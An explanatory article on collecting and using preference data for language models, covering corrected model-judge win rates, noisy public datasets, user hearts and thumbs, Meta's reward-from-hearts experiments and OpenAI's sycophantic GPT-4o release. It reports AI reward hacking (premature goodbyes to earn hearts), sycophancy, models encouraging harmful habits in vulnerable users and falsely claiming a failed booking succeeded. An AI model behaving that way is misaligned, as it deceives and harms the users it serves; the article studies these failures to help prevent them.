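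The rate of AI-generated survey responses depends heavily on the supplier. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded the study and made the detection tool, so it had an interest in a low figure for the industry. The difference between suppliers is still a good reason to test each one separately.

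A preference judgement is a click, so it contains no writing to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the choices. The researchers have a popular chatbot judge the same pairs, then group the pairs by its choice. Within each group, they calculate how often two judges agree on the same pair, then subtract how often one judge's answer to a pair matches the other's answer to a different pair.

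The score is how often the judge agrees with the colleague on the same pair, minus how often the judge's choice on one pair matches the colleague's choice on a different pair. For example, the colleague might choose A on 80% of the pairs where the chatbot chose A. On those pairs, a judge who copies the chatbot always chooses A, so both rates are 80% and the score is zero. A judge who reads the replies and also chooses A on 80% of those pairs would match the colleague 68% of the time across different pairs. On the same pairs they would agree more often, perhaps 76% of the time, because both are responding to the same text, which gives a score of 8 points.

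The method can find people who copy or guess on some pairs and work honestly on the rest. It requires the team to sample a chatbot similar to the one the judges use. The cheating in the experiments was simulated, and an honest judge with unusual taste may also score close to zero. A low score is therefore a reason to check someone's work more closely, but not to refuse to pay them.

Teams can create a similar problem themselves by showing judges a model's suggested answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, reports an experiment with 350 annotators on subjective tasks, in which suggestions made people more confident but no faster. Teams can't take that extra confidence as a sign of better labels.

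### Correcting a model judge with a few human labels

A model judge can compare every pair in a large evaluation set, but its preferences differ from people's. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human judgements to estimate the difference and subtract it. Suppose a model judge prefers the new model on 58% of all items. People also judge 500 of those items. On these, the model judge prefers the new model 60% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. The model judge is 6 points too generous, so

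corrected win rate = 58 − (60 − 54) = 52%

The answer is 52% rather than 54% because, according to the model judge, the 500 items happened to suit the new model slightly better than the full set did.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate when people label one group of items and only the model judge labels the rest. If p is the model judge's win rate on the n items without human labels, and m is the number with them, the variance is

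p(1 − p)/n + (rate of disagreement with people − bias²)/m

With about 10,000 items in all, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 500 human labels. If the model judge and people disagree on 20% of items, the margin of error is about 4 points. The human labels alone would give 4.4 points, so adding thousands of model judgements barely reduces it. At 10% disagreement the margin falls to about 3 points, while at 30% it rises to nearly 5 and the team would do better to ignore the model judge.

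A tuned version avoids that last outcome by giving the model judge less weight when it is less accurate:

corrected win rate = 54 + λ × (58 − 60)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 gives the human result alone. At 20% disagreement, the best λ is about 0.6, and the estimate is 53%, plus or minus about 3.5 points. None of these versions shows that the new model is better, although the uncorrected 58% would have seemed to.

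The correction works only under certain conditions:

- People must judge a random selection of the items. If the team sends them the cases that look doubtful, the measured bias will describe doubtful cases. If it samples some strata more heavily, it needs to apply the usual weights.
- The model judge must be the same throughout, with the same version and instructions.
- The human judgements must be worth aiming at. The method estimates what these people would have chosen on every item, including any liking they have for long replies.

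*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an alternative estimate that uses two accuracy rates, one for items where the right verdict is positive and one for items where it is negative. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, but a team could measure the two rates once and reuse them for later models, which would save a lot of human labelling.

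*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that can mislead. Fiedler had model judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and scored each judge's accuracy as the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1, so guessing scores zero. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In the biology tests, a correction that assumed a judge was equally accurate on both models' answers could rank the worse model first with apparent confidence. The judges were marking correctness, not preference, but the same risk applies to preferences. The 6-point correction above is specific to one pair of models, so the next release needs its own human labels.

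### Five open preference datasets

The labels in public preference datasets are often doubtful. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used the reward model FsfairX to rescore the pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs. The code dataset had fewer such cases, probably because many of its rejected answers contain deliberately inserted bugs.

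If the labels and the reward model each match the underlying preference 84% of the time and err independently, they will disagree on 27% of pairs, so a 20–30% disagreement rate does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong. The reward model, FsfairX, was also trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it was not an independent check on that dataset. A second reward model gave broadly similar results on the two datasets where Djuhera and colleagues compared them, but two reward models can share the same faults.

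Few of these labels are direct human choices. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback. People scored the HelpSteer2 answers, but Djuhera and colleagues chose the winner by averaging scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A wordy, complicated answer could therefore win even if no one preferred it.

Other methods give very different figures. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in a HelpSteer dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, the last two being widely used collections of human preferences. At 48%, the labels in SHP would be little better than random. Yet FsfairX was trained on both HH-RLHF and SHP, so either these estimates are too high or FsfairX is unreliable for checking labels. A team that wants to know a dataset's error rate has to have people re-judge a random sample.

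Reward-model scores can still be useful for filtering. Djuhera and colleagues compared training two models on all the HelpSteer3 pairs with training them on only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label. The filtering raised average benchmark scores by 0.7 and 0.4 points. Keeping only the pairs with the largest score gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7 points, perhaps because it removed too many useful close comparisons. The gains are small, and standard benchmarks don't measure what people prefer.

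### Three judges and three sources of prompts

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, give a rare example of the same people judging answers to prompts from several sources. They trained a small Arabic-English model on expert-written answers grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law, then compared it with a baseline trained without those answers. The leaders of the three expert teams that wrote the training data each contributed 50 new test prompts, and all three judged the answers to all 150 without knowing which model had produced them.

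Overall, the leaders preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases in which both answers failed. The table gives the share of judgements that favoured the new model:

| Judge | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's leader | 64% | 18% | 24% |
| Team 2's leader | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Team 3's leader | 82% | 38% | 62% |
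| **All three** | **80%** | **33%** | **41%** |

The new model's win rate depended heavily on the source of the prompts. It was about 87% on Team 1's prompts and 56% on Team 2's, counting each tie or double failure as half a win. None of the 150 prompts came from users, so the win rate on real traffic could be different again.

Sencar and colleagues found no consistent tendency for judges to favour the new model on their own prompts, although this might be expected because they know what a good answer should contain. Team 3's leader seemed to show this tendency, giving the new model 62% on that team's prompts, against 24% and 36% from the other two leaders. But when the leaders compared the baseline with a version that had also learned from preference pairs, the same leader's 42% on those prompts fell between the others' 24% and 45%.

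Agreement among the three leaders was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two judges) of 0.14 across all the comparisons. Some of the disagreement came from different standards rather than opposite preferences. In the comparison in the table, Team 1's leader marked both answers as failures 32% of the time, while the other two did so about 6% and 5% of the time. Kappa counts "both fail" against "new model is better" as a complete disagreement. All three leaders still preferred the new model overall by a wide margin, so the judgements are good evidence of which model they prefer. The low agreement does make them poor data for training on individual pairs.

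Length may account for part of the preference. The new model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and the new model tended to win more often when its answer was longer relative to the baseline's. The guideline called for completeness, so the judges probably wanted some of the extra words.

The version trained on preference pairs wrote answers about as long as those from the version trained only on expert-written answers. When the leaders compared these two, their agreement fell to a kappa of 0.04, and a quarter of the prompts produced no majority. They preferred the version with preference training in 28% of judgements and the other in 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With judges who agreed so little, 150 prompts were too few to show whether the 5,400 preference pairs had helped.

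## Using reactions from users as preference data

Users know what they wanted from a reply, which paid judges have to guess. Many products let people react to a reply with one click, so a company with millions of users can collect reactions for almost nothing. But most users never react, and a reaction records how the user felt about the reply at that moment, which may differ from how good it was.

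### What users give, and who gives it

Most user signals have more than one possible cause:

| Signal | Some possible causes |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The reply was good or bad, or the user is annoyed by a refusal or a slow product |
| Heart or other emoji | The reply was helpful, or the user is being polite or saying goodbye |
| Choice between two replies | One reply is better, or the user clicked at random to get on with the conversation |
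| Another message | The user is interested, or is still waiting for a correct answer |
| Leaving | The user has finished, or has given up |
| Written correction | The reply was wrong, or the user has changed their mind |

Only a user's choice between two replies gives a preference pair. The other signals each concern a single reply, and nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a different one.

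Suppose an assistant sends a million replies a month and users put a heart on 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Most of the hearts come from people who chat with it for company. The developer tries a new model on the same amount of traffic and has independent judges compare the two.

| Type of request | Replies | Hearts, old model | Hearts, new model | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 50,000 | 750 | 1,050 | 70% |
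| Everything else | 950,000 | 250 | 200 | 45% |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **1,000** | **1,250** | **46.3%** |

Hearts rise by 25%, but the new model is worse on 95% of the traffic and worse overall. The developer would have seen this by weighting the change in each row by its share of traffic, because a 40% rise on 5% of replies and a 20% fall on the rest average to a 17% fall.

Weighting by topic doesn't help when satisfied and dissatisfied users asking about the same topic react at different rates. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), which covers software surveys, notes that both groups click a feedback button more often than people with neutral opinions. With chatbots, dissatisfied users may click the most. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where 34% of replies were good according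 to user ratings, but 83% were good according to the corrected estimate. The odds of a good reply are about 4.9 to 1 at 83% and 0.52 to 1 at 34%, so to produce this gap, unhappy users would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to leave a rating as happy ones.

The ratings alone don't determine that ratio. Suppose 10,000 replies on one topic receive 20 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down. Perhaps 80% of the replies were good, and ratings came from 0.25% of happy users and 4% of unhappy ones. Or perhaps half were good, and the rates were 0.4% and 1.6%. Both explanations fit the counts. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, statistical models without outside information missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points, while a model given rough prior knowledge of response rates was off by 4 to 13. They suggest getting that knowledge from the counts of thumbs up and down, but those counts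 are the same in both explanations above. A safer source is a random sample of all conversations, rated by judges whether or not the user left a rating.

Users can also approve of replies that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory or scripted a break-up message. Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often with signs of regret. Users can only give a reply a lower rating for harm if they notice the harm. The comparison doesn't prove that users would have disliked a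 more careful reply, because they didn't see one.

Written corrections carry more information than clicks. If a user answers "that's last year's tax rate", the developer can pair a corrected reply with the original. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on such feedback improved scores on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that model judges understate the benefit. They had two models revise replies from real conversations, with and without the user's correction. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the correction and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the correction and 26% without it. When only the revision made with the correction fixed the problem, a model judge preferred that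 revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

These figures are rough because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and its agreement with human checks on the real conversations was low (kappa = 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also set aside about half of the corrections because they did not apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not a bad answer.

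### Meta's Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hearts that people gave to replies from Meta's AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning than thumbs up were. When a user's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. People who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so the hearts don't show which replies brought them back.

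Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies. The hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often closed a conversation on a warm note. To turn them into a reward model, the team

1. collected a million replies with up to ten turns of conversation before each, choosing them so that 10% had hearts
2. labelled the replies with hearts 1 and all the others 0
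3. trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label.

The zeros are mostly replies that nobody reacted to, including many that users were happy with. The reward model can still learn which replies are more likely to get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, from different conversations, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably came from recognising conversations in which a heart was likely, since a user who is saying thank you and goodbye may give a heart to almost any polite reply.

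Han and colleagues tested whether a model trained on single replies can choose between two replies to the same request. They split up the pairs in a public preference dataset, kept one reply from each, and found only a 3% drop in accuracy compared with training on pairs. However, they chose at random whether to keep the preferred or the rejected reply, so the request gave no clue to the label, whereas it gives a strong clue when the labels come from hearts.

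The reward model predicted very well which versions of the chatbot would earn more hearts. The researchers had ten versions, none trained directly to earn hearts, reply to the same 10,000 prompts, and used the reward model to score the replies. Each version's average score was compared with the change in how often users gave hearts in live A/B tests, and the correlation was 0.95. Because there were only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

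They then trained a larger Llama model with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
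| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 9.7% gain is less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.034 and a range of roughly 0.7% to 19%, but they treat every prompt as independent, although some people give hearts freely and others never do. On their figures, the gain would stop being significant at the 5% level if the true variance were 17% higher. With ten prompts per user, a correlation of 0.02 between prompts from the same user would raise the variance that much. The gain could have stayed significant despite this in a test with many more than a million prompts per version, but the published calculation uses exactly a million. The 28% gain would remain significant with about nine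 times the variance, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reported drops in helpfulness are 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret, because under the Bradley-Terry model only differences between scores matter. A difference of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the version not trained for hearts about 52% of the time, and a difference of 0.25 means about 56%. At the higher weight, Meta would therefore have gained 280 hearts per million replies, but with a model that loses on helpfulness about 56% of the time.

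The increased use of "bye" was the clearest case of reward hacking. In the training data, replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because satisfied users were already leaving. The model trained most strongly for hearts began saying goodbye to users who had not finished talking. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

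The goodbyes explain little of the gain. Even if each goodbye really doubled the chance of a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

### Why a good predictor made a poor target

The reward model still predicted hearts after its score became a training target. In the two trained versions, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The link between hearts and quality was weaker than the link between the score and hearts.

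Meta had built the ten earlier versions for other purposes, so the ones that earned more hearts may well have been better in other ways. Training on hearts favours any change that earns more of them, whether or not it is useful. Suppose the model writes four replies to a question about a tax deadline, and the warmest one gives the wrong date. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so it would probably score the warmest reply highest, and the model would learn to write more replies like that. Over thousands of training steps, a small preference for warmth adds up to a large change in the model's behaviour.

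They suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would rule out a goodbye in the middle of a question. A team can also keep a signal out of training and use it only to check new models, as Meta did with the first ten versions. (Meta later limited how it used such signals in training its AI characters.)

Average ratings can hide harmful behaviour if only a few users reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models on feedback from simulated users. In one experiment, 2% of the users approved when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average ratings, or tested the model only on ordinary users, would have missed the problem.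 However, the vulnerable users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify than real ones might be. In another experiment, the model learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because simulated users disliked hearing about errors.

Paid annotators also tend to prefer replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, in one dataset of annotators' choices, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply they preferred. Unlike users, though, annotators work from guidelines, which can include an instruction to prefer a correct reply to a pleasing one.

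### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an overly sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward based on thumbs up and down. OpenAI considered thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the new reward had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of that reward.

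Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI uses such tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than the testers' concerns.

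The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to

- treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good
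- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
- improve its offline tests and live experiments, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That aim is sensible, but return visits are not a safe measure of it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, cites four employees who said that users of the new version, called HH internally, were more likely to come back every day. This longer-term signal therefore agreed with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent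 than about whether people get what they came for, but still pays attention to whether they return.

The problem with the A/B test was the users' judgements. Its prompts were real requests, so they could have been perfectly representative. Suppose a user who has just quarrelled with their manager asks whether to resign tonight. One reply tells them to trust their instincts, and the other suggests waiting until morning. The user may well give the first reply a thumbs-up and regret it a month later. A larger sample would measure immediate reactions more precisely, and weighting would make the results reflect all traffic, but neither would show which advice was better. To find that out, the team needs a different kind of judgement on the same requests, such as a trained judge's assessment of whether the reply was honest.

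OpenAI later took a similar approach, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations that resembled production traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These are large improvements, but a model trained against a score can learn to satisfy the grader, so the result would be stronger if people had confirmed it.

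Just before GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day and that some of them were protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. Complaints are also a user signal, but they have the same selection problem as hearts, because they show how strongly a small group feels and very little about the other 99.9%.

### Users as Annotators: finding the careful users

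ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks the user to choose, but some people will click either one just to carry on. A company can't easily detect this by including items with known answers or repeating items, because users write their own prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two replies with models of unequal strength. A careful user should choose the stronger model's reply more often than someone who clicks at random. If μ is the stronger model's win rate among careful people, and η is a user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, then

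P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

With μ at 80%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 80% of the time, a random clicker 50%, and someone with an attentiveness of 0.5 chooses it 65% of the time. The algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users until both estimates settle. The Dawid-Skene model also alternates between two sets of estimates, but it needs several people to judge the same pair, and this algorithm doesn't.

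Distinguishing attentive users from random clickers requires many choices from each person. After 50 choices, an attentive user will have picked the stronger model about 40 times and a random clicker about 25 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. Most people may never see ten comparisons, and even after ten, an attentive user will have picked the stronger model seven times or fewer in about a third of cases.

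Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 30 to 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained models on those users' choices with DPO. Compared with training on everyone's choices, filtering raised the win rate over the original model by 1 to 8 percentage points in eight comparisons. With one pair of models, it rose from 63% to 67%.

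How much filtering helps depends on the gap in quality between the two models. When the stronger model won 74% of comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate from 60% to 64%. When the two models were equally good, the win rate stayed at 59%, because careful and careless users then look the same. A very large gap makes careless users easy to find, but Cai and Li warn that very weak replies can make poor training data. In production, real users would also have to receive those weak replies, and a simulation doesn't show how that affects them.

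The experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The simulated users were careless in exactly the way the method assumes, and the win rates were based on reward-model scores instead of people's choices. Real users might be careless in other ways, such as always clicking the first reply, or reading short replies carefully and long ones hardly at all.

A more serious problem is that the main analysis assumes the stronger model has the same, known win rate on every user's requests. Cai and Li point out that an attentive user whose requests give the stronger model a 60% win rate looks the same as a mostly careless user whose requests give it 100%. If the two models are about equally good at poetry, the filter may discard feedback from careful users who mostly ask for poems, and the trained model will learn less about what they want. Grouping users by subject, or using a reward model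 to estimate a separate win rate for each user, can reduce this problem. Cai and Li tried grouping on simulated users in two groups and recovered the main pattern of attentiveness.

The filter is better suited to selecting training data than to deciding whether to release a model. Users count as careful partly based on how often they choose the model that the developer already believes is stronger, so using the filtered choices to show that this model is better would be circular. The filter also measures attention rather than judgement. If the stronger model is also more flattering, a user who reads carefully and always chooses the flattering response will get a high score.

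## Fine-tuning on the data and testing with live users

After training a model on preference data, a team has to find out whether the model improved. The evaluation prompts have to represent production traffic, but the training prompts can favour requests that the current model handles badly, because the model has the most to learn from them.

### Choosing prompts for training

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that when an algorithm chooses which examples people label, the average error on those examples is biased unless each result is weighted, as in a stratified sample. In training, the same weights can be useless or harmful for a large neural network, because each example mostly affects how the network treats similar inputs. Extra training on hard requests should therefore do little harm to performance on other requests. The study did not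 cover preference pairs, but experiments with language models suggest the same.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding five million training prompts to an original million did not improve a model at ByteDance. The reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, on a scale where 0.5 means equally good, and answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the reference and contained patterns that merely raised the score. The model improved when they kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Keeping 20% or 50% worked less well.

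This selection, combined with training on code and mathematics first, raised a larger model's overall score in human evaluation from 64.4 to 67.6. The selection alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points gained on the harder of two automatic tests. Most of the new prompts came from open sources, so the experiment supports selective training but doesn't show how well it works on production traffic.

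*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for DPO. Training on only the tenth of prompts for which predicted preferences between possible answers varied most gave a win rate of 37.0% on a standard test, against a peak of 36.5% with the full dataset. The difference is too small to mean much, but matching the full dataset with a tenth of the labels would save a lot of money. In *Model Optimization Flywheel*, McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun describe how Shopify samples production conversations that scored badly, has stronger models repair the replies, and trains on the repaired versions. They report better quality and lower serving costs but give no figures.

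A set chosen this way can't also measure progress. Suppose a team picks requests whose logged replies scored in the bottom tenth, and reply quality depends only on luck. If the same model answers those requests again, its new replies will beat the logged ones about 95% of the time. In practice some requests are hard every time, so the false gain will be smaller, but it will still make any new model look better than it is.

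The team should separate training and evaluation data by date as well as by user. Training on data from before a cut-off and evaluating on prompts from after it resembles a real release, in which the model answers requests sent after its training data was collected. Similar prompts can still appear on both sides of the cut-off. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that prompts on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, often repeat from one month to the next, sometimes word for word. The team should therefore delete any training prompt that nearly matches an evaluation prompt, because deleting the evaluation prompt instead would change what the evaluation set represents.

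### How Meta turned traffic into new models

Meta's CharacterFlywheel covers the whole cycle from traffic to release. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters, which users create and share. They developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025. After the launch, a typical cycle had seven steps:

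1. Software removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks.
2. It calculates an embedding for each prompt and drops prompts that are close to others.
3. It adjusts the mix, so that at least 10% of the samples are first turns and no character accounts for more than 3% of conversations.
4. Annotators choose the more engaging of two replies, either at the end of a stored conversation or while they chat with a character. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies.
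5. The team trains reward models on these choices, and smaller models to predict user signals, such as whether someone continues the conversation within ten minutes.
6. For recent prompts, the reward models pick the best of several replies, and the team fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on the winners. It then uses a little DPO for urgent fixes, followed by reinforcement learning.
7. The candidate goes into a seven-day A/B test.

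The first three steps make the sample less like raw traffic. Filtering removes personal and unsafe subjects, and dropping near-duplicates gives common requests less weight. If one character accounted for 15% of conversations, the cap would cut its share to 3%. The minimum for first turns changes the mix only if they make up less than 10% of traffic. The team also favoured conversations in which the model had understood the user well. Later, for reinforcement learning, it favoured prompts that were difficult for the model.

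These choices suit training, but Nie and colleagues used the same pipeline to select their evaluation prompts. They report no weights to restore the original mix of traffic, so their win rates on "user traffic" describe performance on curated traffic. Only the A/B tests measured the models on the requests users actually sent.

### Experiments with labels and prompts

In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies in a sample of user traffic. The team trained reward models on different versions of the labels, then tested each model on single labels and on the pairs where all three annotators had agreed. These are the results for the type of reward model that scores one reply at a time:

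| Labels used in training | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous labels only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label for each pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

The training improved accuracy by about 4 points on unanimous labels but by almost nothing on single labels. A reward model that compares two replies side by side gained 5.0 to 5.8 points on unanimous labels and 1.5 to 2.4 on single ones. Some of this difference is due to dilution. If half of the pairs were unanimous and accuracy on the others stayed the same, a 4-point gain on the unanimous pairs would appear as only 2 points on single labels. A team with only single labels could easily have discarded a useful reward model.

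The choice of training labels hardly mattered, so it is probably not worth paying three people to label each pair when training a reward model, at least for a question as subjective as which reply is more engaging. Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement among labelers.

Reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on labels up to 23 September 2024 matched 72.5% of the annotators' choices in the latest batch of stored conversations, but only 57.2% in the October batch. Over three such steps, accuracy on the next batch was 56% to 62% for stored conversations and 50% to 55% for live chats, where guessing gives 50%. After the team added the new batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to at least 72% for stored conversations and 63% for live chats.

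The September model's score then stayed roughly level, though, at 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three batches of stored conversations. The model may have learned features specific to the batches it had seen, such as the characters, the annotators or the chatbot's writing style at the time. Whatever the cause, the team needs fresh labels for each new version, and should test the reward model on some of them before using it for training.

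*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this cycle with small models, using a larger reward model in place of people. Retraining the reward model on the pooled data from every round, as Meta did, worked better than using only the newest data. The gap between the reward model's scores and the simulated human preferences shrank but never closed, and the gains faded after about three rounds.

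Prompts go out of date too. In the comparison described at the beginning, training on the latest model's traffic raised engagement depth by 10.6%. Recent prompts may matter more for training than prompts in exactly the right proportions, though Meta did not compare the two.

The usual way to find difficult prompts is to pick those whose replies have a low average reward. At Meta, this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because the reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations. This can happen with a Bradley-Terry reward model because its scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. Nie and colleagues therefore had the model write several replies to each prompt and chose the prompts on which scores varied widely. ByteDance could select prompts by their low scores because its reward model compared every reply with a reference answer.

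Real prompts can also pass on the old model's habits. In another experiment, the team removed all emoji from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emoji in a reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Cleaning those turns makes the prompts less realistic, which is acceptable for training, but evaluation prompts should keep the original turns because the new model will have to handle similar conversations.

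### Why version 12 failed

Each group in Meta's A/B tests received about 10% of traffic. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active, counting users who were never active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product. The reward-model columns show how often the model that scored single replies scored the new version higher than the previous one, on user prompts and on prompts from internal testers.

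| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| **12** | **+0.1% ± 0.4** | **−2.9% ± 2.7** | **70.7%** | **43.7%** |
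| 13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as improvements on both measures, but breadth fell slightly for version 8, so the number is six. Not all of the gains came from preference data. They give the same 1.7% figure for version 9 and for the effect of launching image generation, and they name images as the main reason for version 10's gain in breadth.

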